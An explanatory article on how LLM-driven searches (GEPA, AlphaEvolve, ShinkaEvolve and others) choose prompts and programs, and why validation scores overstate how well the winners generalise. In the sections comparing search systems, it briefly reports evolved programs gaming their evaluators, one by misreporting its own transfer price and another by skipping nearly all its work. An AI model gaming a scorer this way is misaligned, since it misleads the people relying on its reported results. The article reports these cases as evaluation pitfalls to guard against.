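# Held-out validation for LLM-optimised prompts, code and agents

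## How an LLM search works and which examples it may see

A large language model (LLM) can improve a piece of text by trial and error. The model writes a new version, a program runs and scores it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. People use these searches to tune prompts, find faster algorithms and redesign software agents. When the budget runs out, the search returns the version with the best score. That version may or may not do better on cases not used in the search. Doing better on those cases is called generalisation, and judging it starts with knowing which examples each part of the search could see.

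*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a pretrained LLM with a systematic evaluator and beat the best-known results on some important mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs. An LLM mutates the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, grades the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar search for prompts, and *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended it to any text, including code and entire agents. GEPA is the running example here because its rules are public and fairly simple.

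### One round of the search

Suppose a company wants a language model to sort support tickets into five departments, and its staff have already labelled 100 tickets with the right department. The company randomly splits the tickets into a search set of 30, a selection set of 30 and a test set of 40.

The artifact is the text that the search rewrites, in this case the prompt that accompanies each ticket. The first version, or seed, is one sentence asking for the name of a department. The evaluator is a short program that runs the prompt on a ticket, compares the answer with the label and returns 1 or 0, along with a line of diagnostic text about what went wrong. For code, that text might be a compiler error or a stack trace. The proposer is the language model that reads all this and writes the next prompt. It can be a different model from the one that sorts the tickets. DSPy is a programming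 framework that includes GEPA, and its guide *GEPA in depth* recommends a strong model for proposing and a cheap one for the scoring runs, which are far more frequent.

A round then goes like this:

1. Before the first round, GEPA scores the seed on all 30 selection tickets and stores each result. The seed gets 18 right.
2. GEPA draws a parent from the pool of candidates. At the start, the seed is the only one.
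3. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three search tickets. The seed gets one right.
4. The proposer receives the current prompt, the three tickets, the model's answers and the evaluator's comments. One comment concerns a customer whom the app charged twice after a crash: the model chose technical support, and the label was billing. The proposer adds a rule that any ticket about a charge goes to billing, whatever caused the charge.
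5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three tickets. It now gets two right.
6. Because the score rose, GEPA runs the new prompt on all 30 selection tickets, where it gets 21 right, and adds it to the pool.

By default, according to GEPA's *Batch Sampling Strategies*, the sampler shuffles the search set and takes minibatches from it in order, so ten rounds cover all 30 search tickets once before any repeat. For step 5, GEPA's *Acceptance Criterion* requires the sum of the minibatch scores to go up, so a tie means rejection unless the user changes the setting. A rejected prompt is never run on the selection set, which saves 30 runs.

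The evaluator's diagnostic text matters a good deal. An evaluator that returns only a number still works, but the proposer then sees little more than a stock sentence stating the score. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a dataset called Facility Support Analysis, giving the proposer either a breakdown of the score by aspect or only the total. The search reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 runs with the breakdown, compared with about 600 runs without it.

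### Choosing a parent and choosing a winner

A minibatch of three tickets is a weak test of a new prompt. Suppose the next round produces a prompt with a new rule about returns. It fixes one of its three minibatch tickets, so GEPA accepts it. On the selection set, however, it gets only 19 tickets right. It solves four that the billing prompt missed but fails six that the billing prompt solved. GEPA still keeps it in the pool, because acceptance depends only on the minibatch.

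To choose which candidate to rewrite next, GEPA records which candidates have the best score on each selection ticket. It drops any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every ticket and better on some. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier, and each one's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to the number of tickets on which it is best, including ties. GEPA therefore doesn't always rewrite the candidate with the highest overall score.

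Suppose the billing prompt in the example solves all 18 of the seed's tickets and three more, so the seed drops out. The billing prompt is best on the 21 tickets it solves, the returns prompt is best on its 19, and they tie at zero on the five that neither solves. That gives counts of 26 and 24, so the billing prompt has a 52% chance of becoming the next parent and the returns prompt has a 48% chance. The weaker prompt stays in play because it solves tickets that the stronger one doesn't. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the two rules on four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, frontier sampling gained an average of 12.44 points over the unoptimised system, while always rewriting the top scorer gained 6.05.

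The rule can miss a good all-round candidate when candidates are scored on only a few things. GEPA's *Candidate Selection Strategies* describes three candidates scored only on accuracy and speed. One is the most accurate, another is the fastest, and the third is good at both but first at neither. GEPA never picks the third as a parent, even though neither of the others beats it on both measures. With 30 tickets, an all-round prompt has many more chances to come first on at least one.

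According to DSPy, GEPA uses the per-ticket frontier only for exploration. At the end, it returns the single candidate with the highest average over the whole selection set.

### The three sets

The search, selection and test sets differ in who sees their examples. The table shows the invented tickets alongside two of the benchmarks on which Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and AIME is an American mathematics competition.

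| | Search set | Selection set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common names | training, feedback | validation, Pareto | test, held-out |
| What the proposer reads | examples, labels, outputs, comments | nothing | nothing |
| What the scores decide | whether a rewrite enters the pool | the next parent and the winner | nothing |
| Support tickets | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| HotpotQA questions | 150 | 300 | 300 |
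| AIME questions | 45 | 45 | 30, each run five times |

The search set cannot measure generalisation, because the proposer may copy from it. GEPA's standard instruction to the proposer is to identify all the niche and domain-specific facts in the examples, since the model that later does the task may not have them. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that early prompts sometimes contain content from particular training examples and that later ones are more general. A prompt that quotes a ticket and its label will score well on that ticket but may not help with others.

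The selection set is better protected because the proposer never sees its tickets and so cannot quote them. Their scores still affect the search, which uses them each time it draws a parent and again when it makes the final choice. GEPA uses most of its run budget on the selection set. Agrawal and colleagues found that it needed between 79 and 737 runs on training examples to reach its best prompts, not counting the selection runs.

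Test scores must not feed back into the search. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) separates the stages about as cleanly as possible. It builds a pool of prompts, freezes it, uses a fixed budget to validate some of them, and chooses a winner without using test scores.

The size of each set is a trade-off. GEPA recommends splitting the non-test examples 80/20 between training and validation when there are more than 200, and 50/50 when there are fewer. The ticket split follows the 50/50 rule. The five runs per AIME question in the table average out the model's randomness, but the sample is still only 30 questions.

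### Why a "validation" score is not an unseen score

The usual names invite a mistake. "Validation" suggests an independent check, and the programming reference for GEPA's *optimize anything* calls this set a "held-out validation set". It is held out from the proposer. It is not held out from the search as a whole, because the search picks its winner there. The formal objective that Agrawal and colleagues state for artifacts meant to generalise makes this plain. Given selection examples $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and a score $s(x, e)$ for artifact $x$ on example $e$, the goal is to find the $x$ that maximises

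$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s(x, e_j).$$

The same passage says this set "measures generalization to unseen examples", but it cannot fully do that while also being used to select the best version. When a search tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest average, that average is partly due to luck and tends to overstate how good the version is. The paper's main results do not depend on the ambiguous word, since the paper reports separate test scores for tasks such as AIME.

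Programs with the same validation gain can have very different test gains. *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (2026) evolves programs that build new input columns for tables of data, and it selects them on validation data alone. On a small medical dataset called arrhythmia, two variants of the method both improved validation accuracy by 5.88%, but their test gains were 2.04% and 6.12%.

Some searches have no separate selection set. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) points out that FunSearch returns the highest-scoring program it has found. The same scores therefore guide the search and choose the result. GEPA also uses the same scores for both if the user supplies only one set of examples, and DSPy then logs a warning that GEPA will overfit its prompts to them. The overfitting is harmless if the user only wants to solve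 those examples and doesn't need the prompts to work on new ones.

A test set can lose its held-out status even if the proposer never sees its contents. For a study of biomedical text classification, *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search over 29 candidate prompts and scored each on 100 labelled examples. Those examples never appeared inside a prompt, but they came from the test split, and the scores on them guided the selection. The researchers later switched to validation data for development, and they state that the switch does not restore held-out status for prompts they had already chosen. A test set also becomes a selection set whenever a team checks the test score, changes a setting and runs the search again.

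### The generalisation gap

The standard measure of the problem is a subtraction. Let $x^*$ be the winner, $V$ the selection set and $T$ the test set. The generalisation gap is

$$G(x^*) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{e \in V} s(x^*, e) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{e \in T} s(x^*, e).$$

If the winning ticket prompt gets 25 of 30 selection tickets right (83.3%) and 30 of 40 test tickets (75%), the gap is 8.3 points. The gap can be much larger when it is computed with the search set, whose examples the proposer read, instead of $V$.

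Part of a gap may have nothing to do with the search, for example if the 40 test tickets happen to be harder. Running the seed on both sets can reveal this, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, build the comparison into their definitions. They call the gap for a single artifact its "inflation", and they define the overstatement of a gain as the final artifact's inflation minus the seed's. If the seed scores 60% on the selection tickets and 55% on the test tickets, its inflation is 5 points and the final artifact's is 8.3. The search then appears to have added 23.3 points but really added 20, an overstatement of 3.3 points. With sets this small, that is a difference of one selection ticket, which is too little to read much into.

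The correction can be large. In the GEPA team's experiment on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, the seed agent scored 56.5% on validation and 32.5% on test, a gap of 24 points. The evolved agent scored 93.5% and 89.5%, a gap of 4. The gain was therefore 37 points on validation and 57 on test. The test puzzles were evidently much harder for the seed, so the final gap of 4 points is weak evidence on its own of how far the search had fitted its validation puzzles.

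### New examples of the same kind, and of another kind

The 40 test tickets came from the same shuffled pile as the other 60, so they cover the same months and products. This is a same-distribution test: a score on them estimates how the prompt would do on further tickets from that pile. Shuffling can still put copies of the same complaint, forwarded by two customers, into different sets, in which case the test ticket is hardly new. Hu and Tang exclude their 600 test items from the search by item number and, for one dataset, also check for overlapping text.

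An out-of-distribution test uses examples of a different kind. For the company, these might be tickets from a country it has just entered or from next year's product line. In GEPA's LiveBench-Math benchmark, Agrawal and colleagues shuffled 368 questions and split them into three equal parts, so the test questions were the same kind as those used in the search. For IFBench, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as answering only yes or no, they drew the search and selection sets from a separate training collection and tested on 58 kinds of constraint chosen to be new. AIME falls somewhere between the two, because they used the 2022–2024 papers for the search and the 2025 paper of the same exam for the test.

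A prompt can pass a test on held-out tickets from the same period and fail on tickets from another period. Suppose the company recalled a kettle while it was collecting the tickets, so nearly every ticket mentioning the kettle belonged to returns. A proposer that detects this pattern will write a rule sending kettle tickets to returns. The rule raises the score on the search, selection and test sets, and the generalisation gap stays close to zero, but the rule stops working when the recall ends. Exposing the problem takes tickets from another period, because the pattern runs through all 100 original tickets and would remain however they were reshuffled.

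## Searching for one solution or for something that works on new cases

The ticket prompt needs a test set because the company will use it on tickets that customers haven't written yet. Many searches have no such future cases. Someone who wants the best way to fit 26 circles into a square, or the fastest code for one calculation on one graphics chip, only needs the search to solve that problem. Agrawal and colleagues built optimize_anything to handle both situations, which differ in what the search returns and what evidence the user needs.

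### Three modes and their objectives

The user picks a mode by supplying data or leaving it out. With no dataset, the system runs a single-task search. The evaluator scores each artifact $x$ directly, and the goal is

$$\max_x \; s(x).$$

If the user supplies a dataset of related problems $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the system runs a multi-task search. Agrawal and colleagues write the objective as the best average,

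$$\max_x \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x, e_i),$$

but this formula describes a single artifact, and their system returns several. It keeps a shared pool $P$ of candidates, and at the end each problem takes the candidate that scores best on it:

$$x_i^* = \arg\max_{x \in P} \; s(x, e_i).$$

Suppose candidate A scores 9 on the first problem and 2 on the second, while candidate B scores 6 on both. B has the better average, 6 against 5.5, but the second rule selects A for the first problem and B for the second.

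Generalisation mode also needs a selection set. Its objective is the average over selection examples from the previous section, and it returns one artifact for use on examples outside both sets. The multi-task objective has the same form, but it averages over the problems the user wants solved, whereas the examples in generalisation mode represent other problems.

| Mode | Data supplied | Output | Example |
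|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | none | one solution | a packing of 26 circles |
| Multi-task | related problems | one solution per problem | code for 31 operations on a graphics chip |
| Generalisation | search and selection examples | one artifact for unseen examples | a prompt for AIME questions, an agent for ARC-AGI puzzles |

### Why a packing needs a verifier and a prompt needs a test set

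In the packing problem, the circles can have different sizes but may not overlap or leave the square. The score is the sum of their radii. A solution is a list of 26 centres and radii, and Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, shows how to check one completely. Four inequalities per circle confirm that it stays within the four sides. One inequality per pair confirms that the two circles don't overlap:

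$$(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2 \ge (r_i + r_j)^2.$$

For 26 circles and 325 pairs, there are 104 + 325 = 429 inequalities. Agarwal's program checks them with exact fractions, so rounding errors can't cause it to accept an invalid packing.

A packing that passes all 429 checks is valid and its score is known, no matter how many candidates the search tried or how lucky the winner was. A test set would add nothing, because there are no other squares on which the packing might fail. The ticket prompt's score of 25 out of 30 is also known, but the company wants to know how the prompt will do on next month's tickets. The 30 tickets give only an estimate of that, and choosing the winning prompt by its score on them tends to inflate the estimate.

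A packing can pass the check without being the best possible. The best packing found so far has a sum of about 2.635983, and Agarwal proved that no packing can have a sum above 2.7169. Nobody knows where in that 3% range the maximum lies.

The result depends entirely on the verifier, so small differences between verifiers matter. The main run in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source search system of the same name, used a verifier that allowed errors of up to a millionth. Shrinking every radius by a hundred-millionth made the packing exactly valid and lowered the sum of the radii by 0.00000026. A separate run with an exact verifier reached a sum of 2.635978, about five millionths below the best known. The tolerance made little difference here, but two systems can be meaningfully compared at the sixth decimal place only if both used the same verifier.

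These searches usually evolve a program that computes a packing. Someone who only wants the packing can throw the program away, but anyone who plans to run it on 27 or 50 circles needs to test whether it generalises to those sizes.

### Solving one problem, or several together

For the 26 circles, Agrawal and colleagues started from a simple program whose packing scored 0.98. After each run, the evaluator returned the score, the overlaps, any circles crossing the boundary and a picture of the packing. Using this feedback, the proposer switched to linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values under linear constraints, when the radii collapsed, and to a method that also moved the centres when their positions were limiting the score. With GPT-5.1 as the proposer, the search reached 2.63598 after 63 evaluations and cost $3.18.

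The researchers ran OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, with the same model. It reached a score of 2.4583 after 100 evaluations and 2.6307 after 200, and the longer search cost $6.85. They report one score for each setting and no repeat runs.

The multi-task experiment optimised a prompt for writing CUDA kernels, which are programs that run on Nvidia graphics chips. The search covered 31 operations from KernelBench, a benchmark of operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch. For each kernel, the evaluator compiled the code, compared its output with PyTorch's and timed it. Of the final kernels, 87% were at least as fast as PyTorch, 48% were at least 10% faster and 25% were at least 20% faster. Each operation kept its own best result, so these figures don't measure how well any one prompt would do on a new operation.

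Agrawal and colleagues tested whether sharing had helped by taking the ten problems on which the multi-task search had done best and optimising each one alone, with an equivalent budget per problem. The multi-task search did better, but the choice of problems favoured it, since some of those ten had probably benefited from luck the first time. A second comparison, on 20 randomly chosen operations, is fairer. The multi-task search matched PyTorch on 18 of the 20, compared with 10 for separate searches. It also reached speedups of at least 10% on more operations, 8 compared with 5, but both approaches reached at least 20% on 3.

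In circle packing, searching over several tasks together lowered the score. A search devoted to one number of circles scored 2.6360, a joint search over seven tasks scored 2.6313, and one over eleven scored 2.5973. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference between circle packing and kernels to what the tasks have in common. Loading four numbers from memory at once speeds up many kernels on the same chip, so a trick found for one operation is a good starting point for the next. But the best arrangement of circles changes unpredictably with their number, so candidates from other sizes mostly add noise.

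*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a different experience with AlphaEvolve in geometry, where searching related problem sizes together significantly improved results. One problem was to place points so that the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between them is as small as possible. The researchers searched several numbers of points and dimensions together, expecting that a good search method for one case would suit others. They matched the best-known results for most cases and improved two, 16 points in the plane and 14 in three-dimensional space.

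So a search method can carry over even when the arrangements it finds do not. The budget may partly explain why packing suffered in optimize_anything, which also evolves search code. Each additional task leaves fewer attempts for the others, and AlphaEvolve typically draws thousands of samples from its language models, whereas the packing search needed only 63 evaluations. Sharing helps when a task gains more from what it borrows than it loses by having fewer attempts. Neither group ran an experiment that varied borrowing and the number of attempts separately.

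### AlphaEvolve's two modes

AlphaEvolve's search mode is a form of specialisation. Each program in the population is itself a search method. The evaluator gives it the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it. The program's score is that of the best construction it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of fast attempts. The result is often a chain of methods, each suited to one stage of one problem. These methods may be useless elsewhere, which is acceptable because the user wants the construction itself.

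In generalizer mode, the user wants a program that solves the problem for every size $n$. The evaluator can only try some sizes. If $N$ is the set of sizes it tries and $x(n)$ is what program $x$ builds for size $n$, the search maximises

$$\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} s(x(n), n).$$

The sizes play the same role as the selection tickets. In mathematics, however, a proof can sometimes replace the test set, because it covers every size at once. One easy problem is to find how far a stack of $n$ identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. AlphaEvolve produced the correct general formula after one or two iterations.

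#### Nikodym sets

Nikodym sets are a harder case. They are subsets of a $d$-dimensional grid of $p^d$ points, where $p$ is prime and arithmetic wraps around at $p$. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The challenge is to make the set small. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that build such a set for any prime, and the evaluator averaged the normalised sizes over many large primes.

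In three dimensions, it found a promising construction from complicated high-degree surfaces, which Google's reasoning system Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added probabilistic ideas and proved that for any fixed $d \ge 3$ there are Nikodym sets with at most

$$p^d - \left(\frac{d-2}{\log 2} + 1 + o(1)\right) p^{d-1}\log p$$

points, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $p$ grows. In three dimensions, the set leaves out about $2.44\,p^2 \log p$ points. This improved on the best previous construction. The search supplied the starting idea, and the guarantee for all large primes came from the proof.

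A two-dimensional version, in which the grid has $q^2$ points and $q$ is the square of a prime, shows how much the prompt can matter. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that leave out on the order of $q \log q$ points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, and it eventually found several ways to do so. For $q$ near 10,000, ignoring constants, that is a million points instead of about 92,000. In another run, AlphaEvolve reproduced a construction from a published paper when asked, and improved on it slightly. The improvement came from heuristics that happen to work well for small primes, so it may disappear for larger ones.

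#### A program that worked only on perfect squares

Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an $n \times n$ grid, without overlaps, so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. When $n$ is a perfect square, the answer is $n + 2\sqrt{n} - 3$. A 36 × 36 grid needs 45 tiles, whereas an easy construction uses 70.

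The prompt asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for all $n$, but the researchers scored programs only on perfect squares, so the search did not reward following that instruction. The resulting program found the optimal tiling for every perfect square but performed inconsistently on other sizes. Testing it on more perfect squares would not have revealed the problem.

A subtler failure arose because a computer can only test primes of limited size. The researchers wanted sets of $N$ numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, that produce few distinct sums and few distinct products, with $N$ close to $\sqrt{p}$. Known constructions keep the larger of the two counts to about $N^{3/2}$. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better. After studying the program, the researchers concluded that the gain arose because the sets were still relatively small, at around 30,000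 numbers, and that it would become negligible as $p$ grew. Tests on new primes of the same size would have confirmed the apparent improvement, so it took mathematical analysis to show that it would not last.

The information shown to the proposer can also affect generalisation. When the researchers wanted a readable program that worked over a wide range of sizes, they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small $n$. They found that this encouraged more fundamental ideas than showing it a lot of data. This is a lesson from their experience, and they did not support it with a controlled comparison.

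### Comparing searches when only the best attempt counts

For one problem with an exact verifier, a lucky run is as good as a skilful one, since the packing is valid either way. Luck does distort comparisons between search methods. If a single run reaches a target with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs reaches it is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A method that succeeds in a third of its runs has a 70% chance of at least one success in three runs and a 96% chance in eight. Comparing the best of eight runs of one method with a single run of another therefore mostly reflects how many runs each method was given.

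The number of runs can change which method leads. Suppose method A always scores 10, while method B scores 20 one time in ten and 5 otherwise. B averages 6.5, so A looks better over a single run. Over 40 runs, B has a 98.5% chance of scoring 20 at least once.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, looked for this effect in three evolutionary systems: OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. They ran each one on five tasks with the model GPT-5 mini. Every combination of system and task got 40 independent runs, which they call seeds, of 200 iterations each, or 8,000 proposals in all. If $f(x_{i,s})$ is the score of the candidate that run $i$ produces at iteration $s$, the best result from $k$ runs of $t$ iterations is

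$$B_k(t) = \max_{i \le k}\; \max_{s \le t}\; f(x_{i,s}).$$

The researchers calculated the expected value of $B_k(t)$ over random choices of $k$ runs from the 40, which gave them a result for every smaller budget without new searches. The table shows three of the tasks at the full 200 iterations. Higher scores are better.

| System | Cloudcast (×10⁻³), 1 run | 40 runs | Heilbronn (×10⁻²), 1 run | 40 runs | Circle packing, 1 run | 40 runs |
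|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 | 2.6141 | 2.6360 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 | 2.5472 | 2.6234 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 | 2.6137 | 2.6358 |

The Cloudcast task is to send data cheaply between cloud regions. EvoX comes last with one run and first with 40, while OpenEvolve drops from second to last. However, Oved, Pony and colleagues found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) that the top EvoX program had misreported its own transfer price. With such programs removed and spending held equal, EvoX and AdaEvolve are about level, so EvoX's first place is doubtful. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. It gives cleaner evidence because its evaluator checks the output itself. AdaEvolve leads there with one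 run and EvoX with 40, though by less than 1%.

The earlier circle-packing results for optimize_anything and OpenEvolve differed by about 0.005. In the table, OpenEvolve's expected score rises by 0.076 between one run and 40. The models differ, but when luck can change scores this much, one run of each system can't establish which is better on average. The losses that Agrawal and colleagues found from packing several sizes together, 0.005 and 0.039, are also smaller than 0.076.

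The best way to divide a fixed budget between runs and iterations also varied by method. Using a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Any single setting would have put one of them at a disadvantage. More runs also expose more faults in evaluators. One evaluator accepted a transaction scheduler that skipped nearly all its work.

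### Evolution against independent sampling

Evolutionary search is only worthwhile if reading earlier results helps the proposer. The simplest check is to request many programs independently and keep the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tried this on nine mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve work. It also tested a sequential version that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models with a budget of $20 per problem.

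Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a few of these results might change on a repeat. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve came first with 2.63598, followed by sequential sampling with 2.63590 and independent sampling with 2.632.

Several newer systems have beaten AlphaEvolve's published packing, which scores 2.63586, but this is little evidence about AlphaEvolve as a search method. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve's creators published a simplified packing with truncated values because earlier records went to only three digits. The paper describes further gains as "largely a function of computational investment", and a brief later run of AlphaEvolve beat the refinements others had made in the meantime.

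Advice in the prompt and the formulation of the problem, both separate from the search method, made a large difference in the experiments of Gideoni and colleagues. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best-known score and suggestions for where to put larger and smaller circles. All three runs with this prompt reached the system's published result, compared with one in three with a minimal prompt. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem where lower is better, every method improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

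Comparing equal numbers of proposals may still be unfair, because an evolutionary prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, and both grow during the run. In their token study, Oved and colleagues found that an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, with an average ratio of nearly six to one. They therefore gave both approaches the same number of tokens. They also removed programs that exploited the scorer. The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's, with the range across the three systems. The second model is Claude Haiku 4.5 for the two mathematical tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the others.

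| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat independent sampling by more than 5% only on Heilbronn. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage largely vanishes, but percentages understate it on some tasks. A 4% margin on circle packing is about 0.1 in the sum of radii, hundreds of times the gap between the published AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve packings. The comparison also had to stop when the independent samples ran out, while evolution was still improving and sampling had mostly levelled off. The advantage also depends on the model. On Cloudcast, the two methods nearly tied with GPT-5 mini, but evolution led by more than 50% with Gemini.

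Evolution also did well in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolves control programs for mobile networks. Each setup had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone gained little after the first proposals, while all three evolutionary variants kept improving. However, the budgets were matched only by number of proposals, so evolution may have used more tokens.

A conventional genetic algorithm, which mutates candidates without a language model, is another useful baseline. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares one with an LLM-guided search for quantum error-correcting codes. The genetic algorithm scored 47% higher on a measure of how much information the codes can hold, and it used 14,000 evaluations while the LLM-guided search used 213,000. The measure does not cover how well a code protects against errors,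 and the genetic algorithm received no feedback on that. It found working codes at two sizes where the LLM-guided search had failed, but their figure of merit was at most 4.0, compared with 12.0 for the LLM-guided search's best code.

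## Why the winning score is too high, and what a separate selection set changes

When a search keeps its highest-scoring candidate, that candidate's score is usually too high, because the search favours candidates that scored well by luck. This selection bias occurs even when the evaluator is sound and the proposer has memorised nothing. A short calculation gives its size.

### Twenty prompts of equal quality

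Suppose the ticket company's search produces 20 prompts, and each of them would sort exactly 60% of all future tickets correctly. The company scores every prompt on 50 tickets. Assume for now that the tickets one prompt gets right have no bearing on which tickets another gets right. For a prompt with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ examples, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069,$$

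or 6.9 points. About two-thirds of such prompts score between 53% and 67%. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is

$$60 + 1.87 \times 6.9 \approx 73\%.$$

If the seed scored 60%, the winner's 73% makes it appear that the search added 13 points, but the winner gets only 60% on fresh tickets, so the search has added nothing.

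With 1,000 tickets, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points and the expected top score to about 63%. The table gives the expected top score for other combinations, all with a true accuracy of 60%.

| Candidates | 50 examples | 200 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.9% | 62.9% | 61.3% |
| 20 | 72.9% | 66.5% | 62.9% |
| 100 | 77.4% | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Halving the excess in the winning score takes four times as many examples. The number of candidates matters less, since going from 20 to 100 raises the excess by only about a third.

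When the prompts differ in quality, as they usually do, noise can also make a worse prompt win. Suppose one of the 20 prompts has a true accuracy of 65% and the other 19 are at 60%. The better prompt comes first only about one time in six on 50 tickets, compared with about nine times in ten on 1,000.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006). *The Optimizer's Curse* studies people who rank alternatives, such as investments, by estimated value. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example of three alternatives that each have a true value of zero. Each estimate is right on average and has a standard deviation of one, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The top row of the table is the same case in different units, since 0.85 × 6.9 is 5.9 points. The overestimate shrinks as the true values of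 the alternatives move apart, because quality then decides the winner more often than luck does. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected errors in their original simulation.

Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In the simplest version, every score $s$ moves toward the average $\mu$, and it moves further when the scores are noisier:

$$\hat{p} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(s - \mu).$$

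Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies. If the company knows from earlier searches that its prompts average 60% and that $\tau$ is about 3 points, it would adjust a score of 73% on 50 tickets to about 62%. This corrects the reported score but doesn't change the ranking of candidates that all ran on the same number of examples. It also requires a good guess at $\tau$, which a test set doesn't.

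### Related candidates and repeated use

Candidates in a real search are seldom independent. A rewritten prompt gives the same answer as its parent on most tickets, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected top score of the 20 prompts on 50 tickets is 66.5% instead of 73%. Shared luck, such as an easy set of 50 tickets, still raises every prompt's score, but it also raises the seed's score, so it cancels out when the company subtracts the seed's score to find the gain.

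Reusing the same examples can make the bias much larger, because a search that builds on earlier winners can accumulate their lucky gains. Suppose the 50 tickets cover ten topics, five tickets per topic, and the prompt has one rule for each topic. The search tries ten versions of each rule and keeps the one that does best on that topic's five tickets. Every version has a true accuracy of 60%, but the best of ten averages 4.54 correct out of five, so the assembled prompt scores about 91%. This search takes about 90 rewrites, whereas the best of 90 unrelated prompts would score only about 77%. Both winners would average 60% on fresh tickets.

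The difference arises because choosing rule by rule amounts to picking the best of ten billion combinations. Real searches rarely separate this neatly, and a proposer that sees only an overall score can't tell as easily which part of a prompt was lucky. A search can fit itself less closely to the scores when it gets less information from them. The next section gives a bound on this effect.

### When more searching makes the result worse

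An inflated score does little damage if the search still picks a good candidate. It is more serious that the search may replace a good candidate with a worse one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measures how often this happens when people tune hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm, such as the depth of a decision tree. Hyperparameter tuning predates language models but uses the same kind of loop. A program proposes settings, trains a model with them, scores it on validation data and keeps the best settings.

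Let $x_t^*$ be the setting in the lead after $t$ trials, judged by validation error, and let $\text{test}(x)$ be the true error of setting $x$ on new data. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as

$$\text{test}(x_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t}\, \text{test}(x_{t'}^*),$$

which is the amount by which the current leader is worse than the best earlier leader. Suppose three successive leaders have true errors of 40%, 32% and 35%. The search has overtuned by 3 points. It had at one time gained 8 points and has lost 3 of them, so its relative overtuning is 3/8, or 0.375. A relative value above 1 means that the search ended up worse than where it began.

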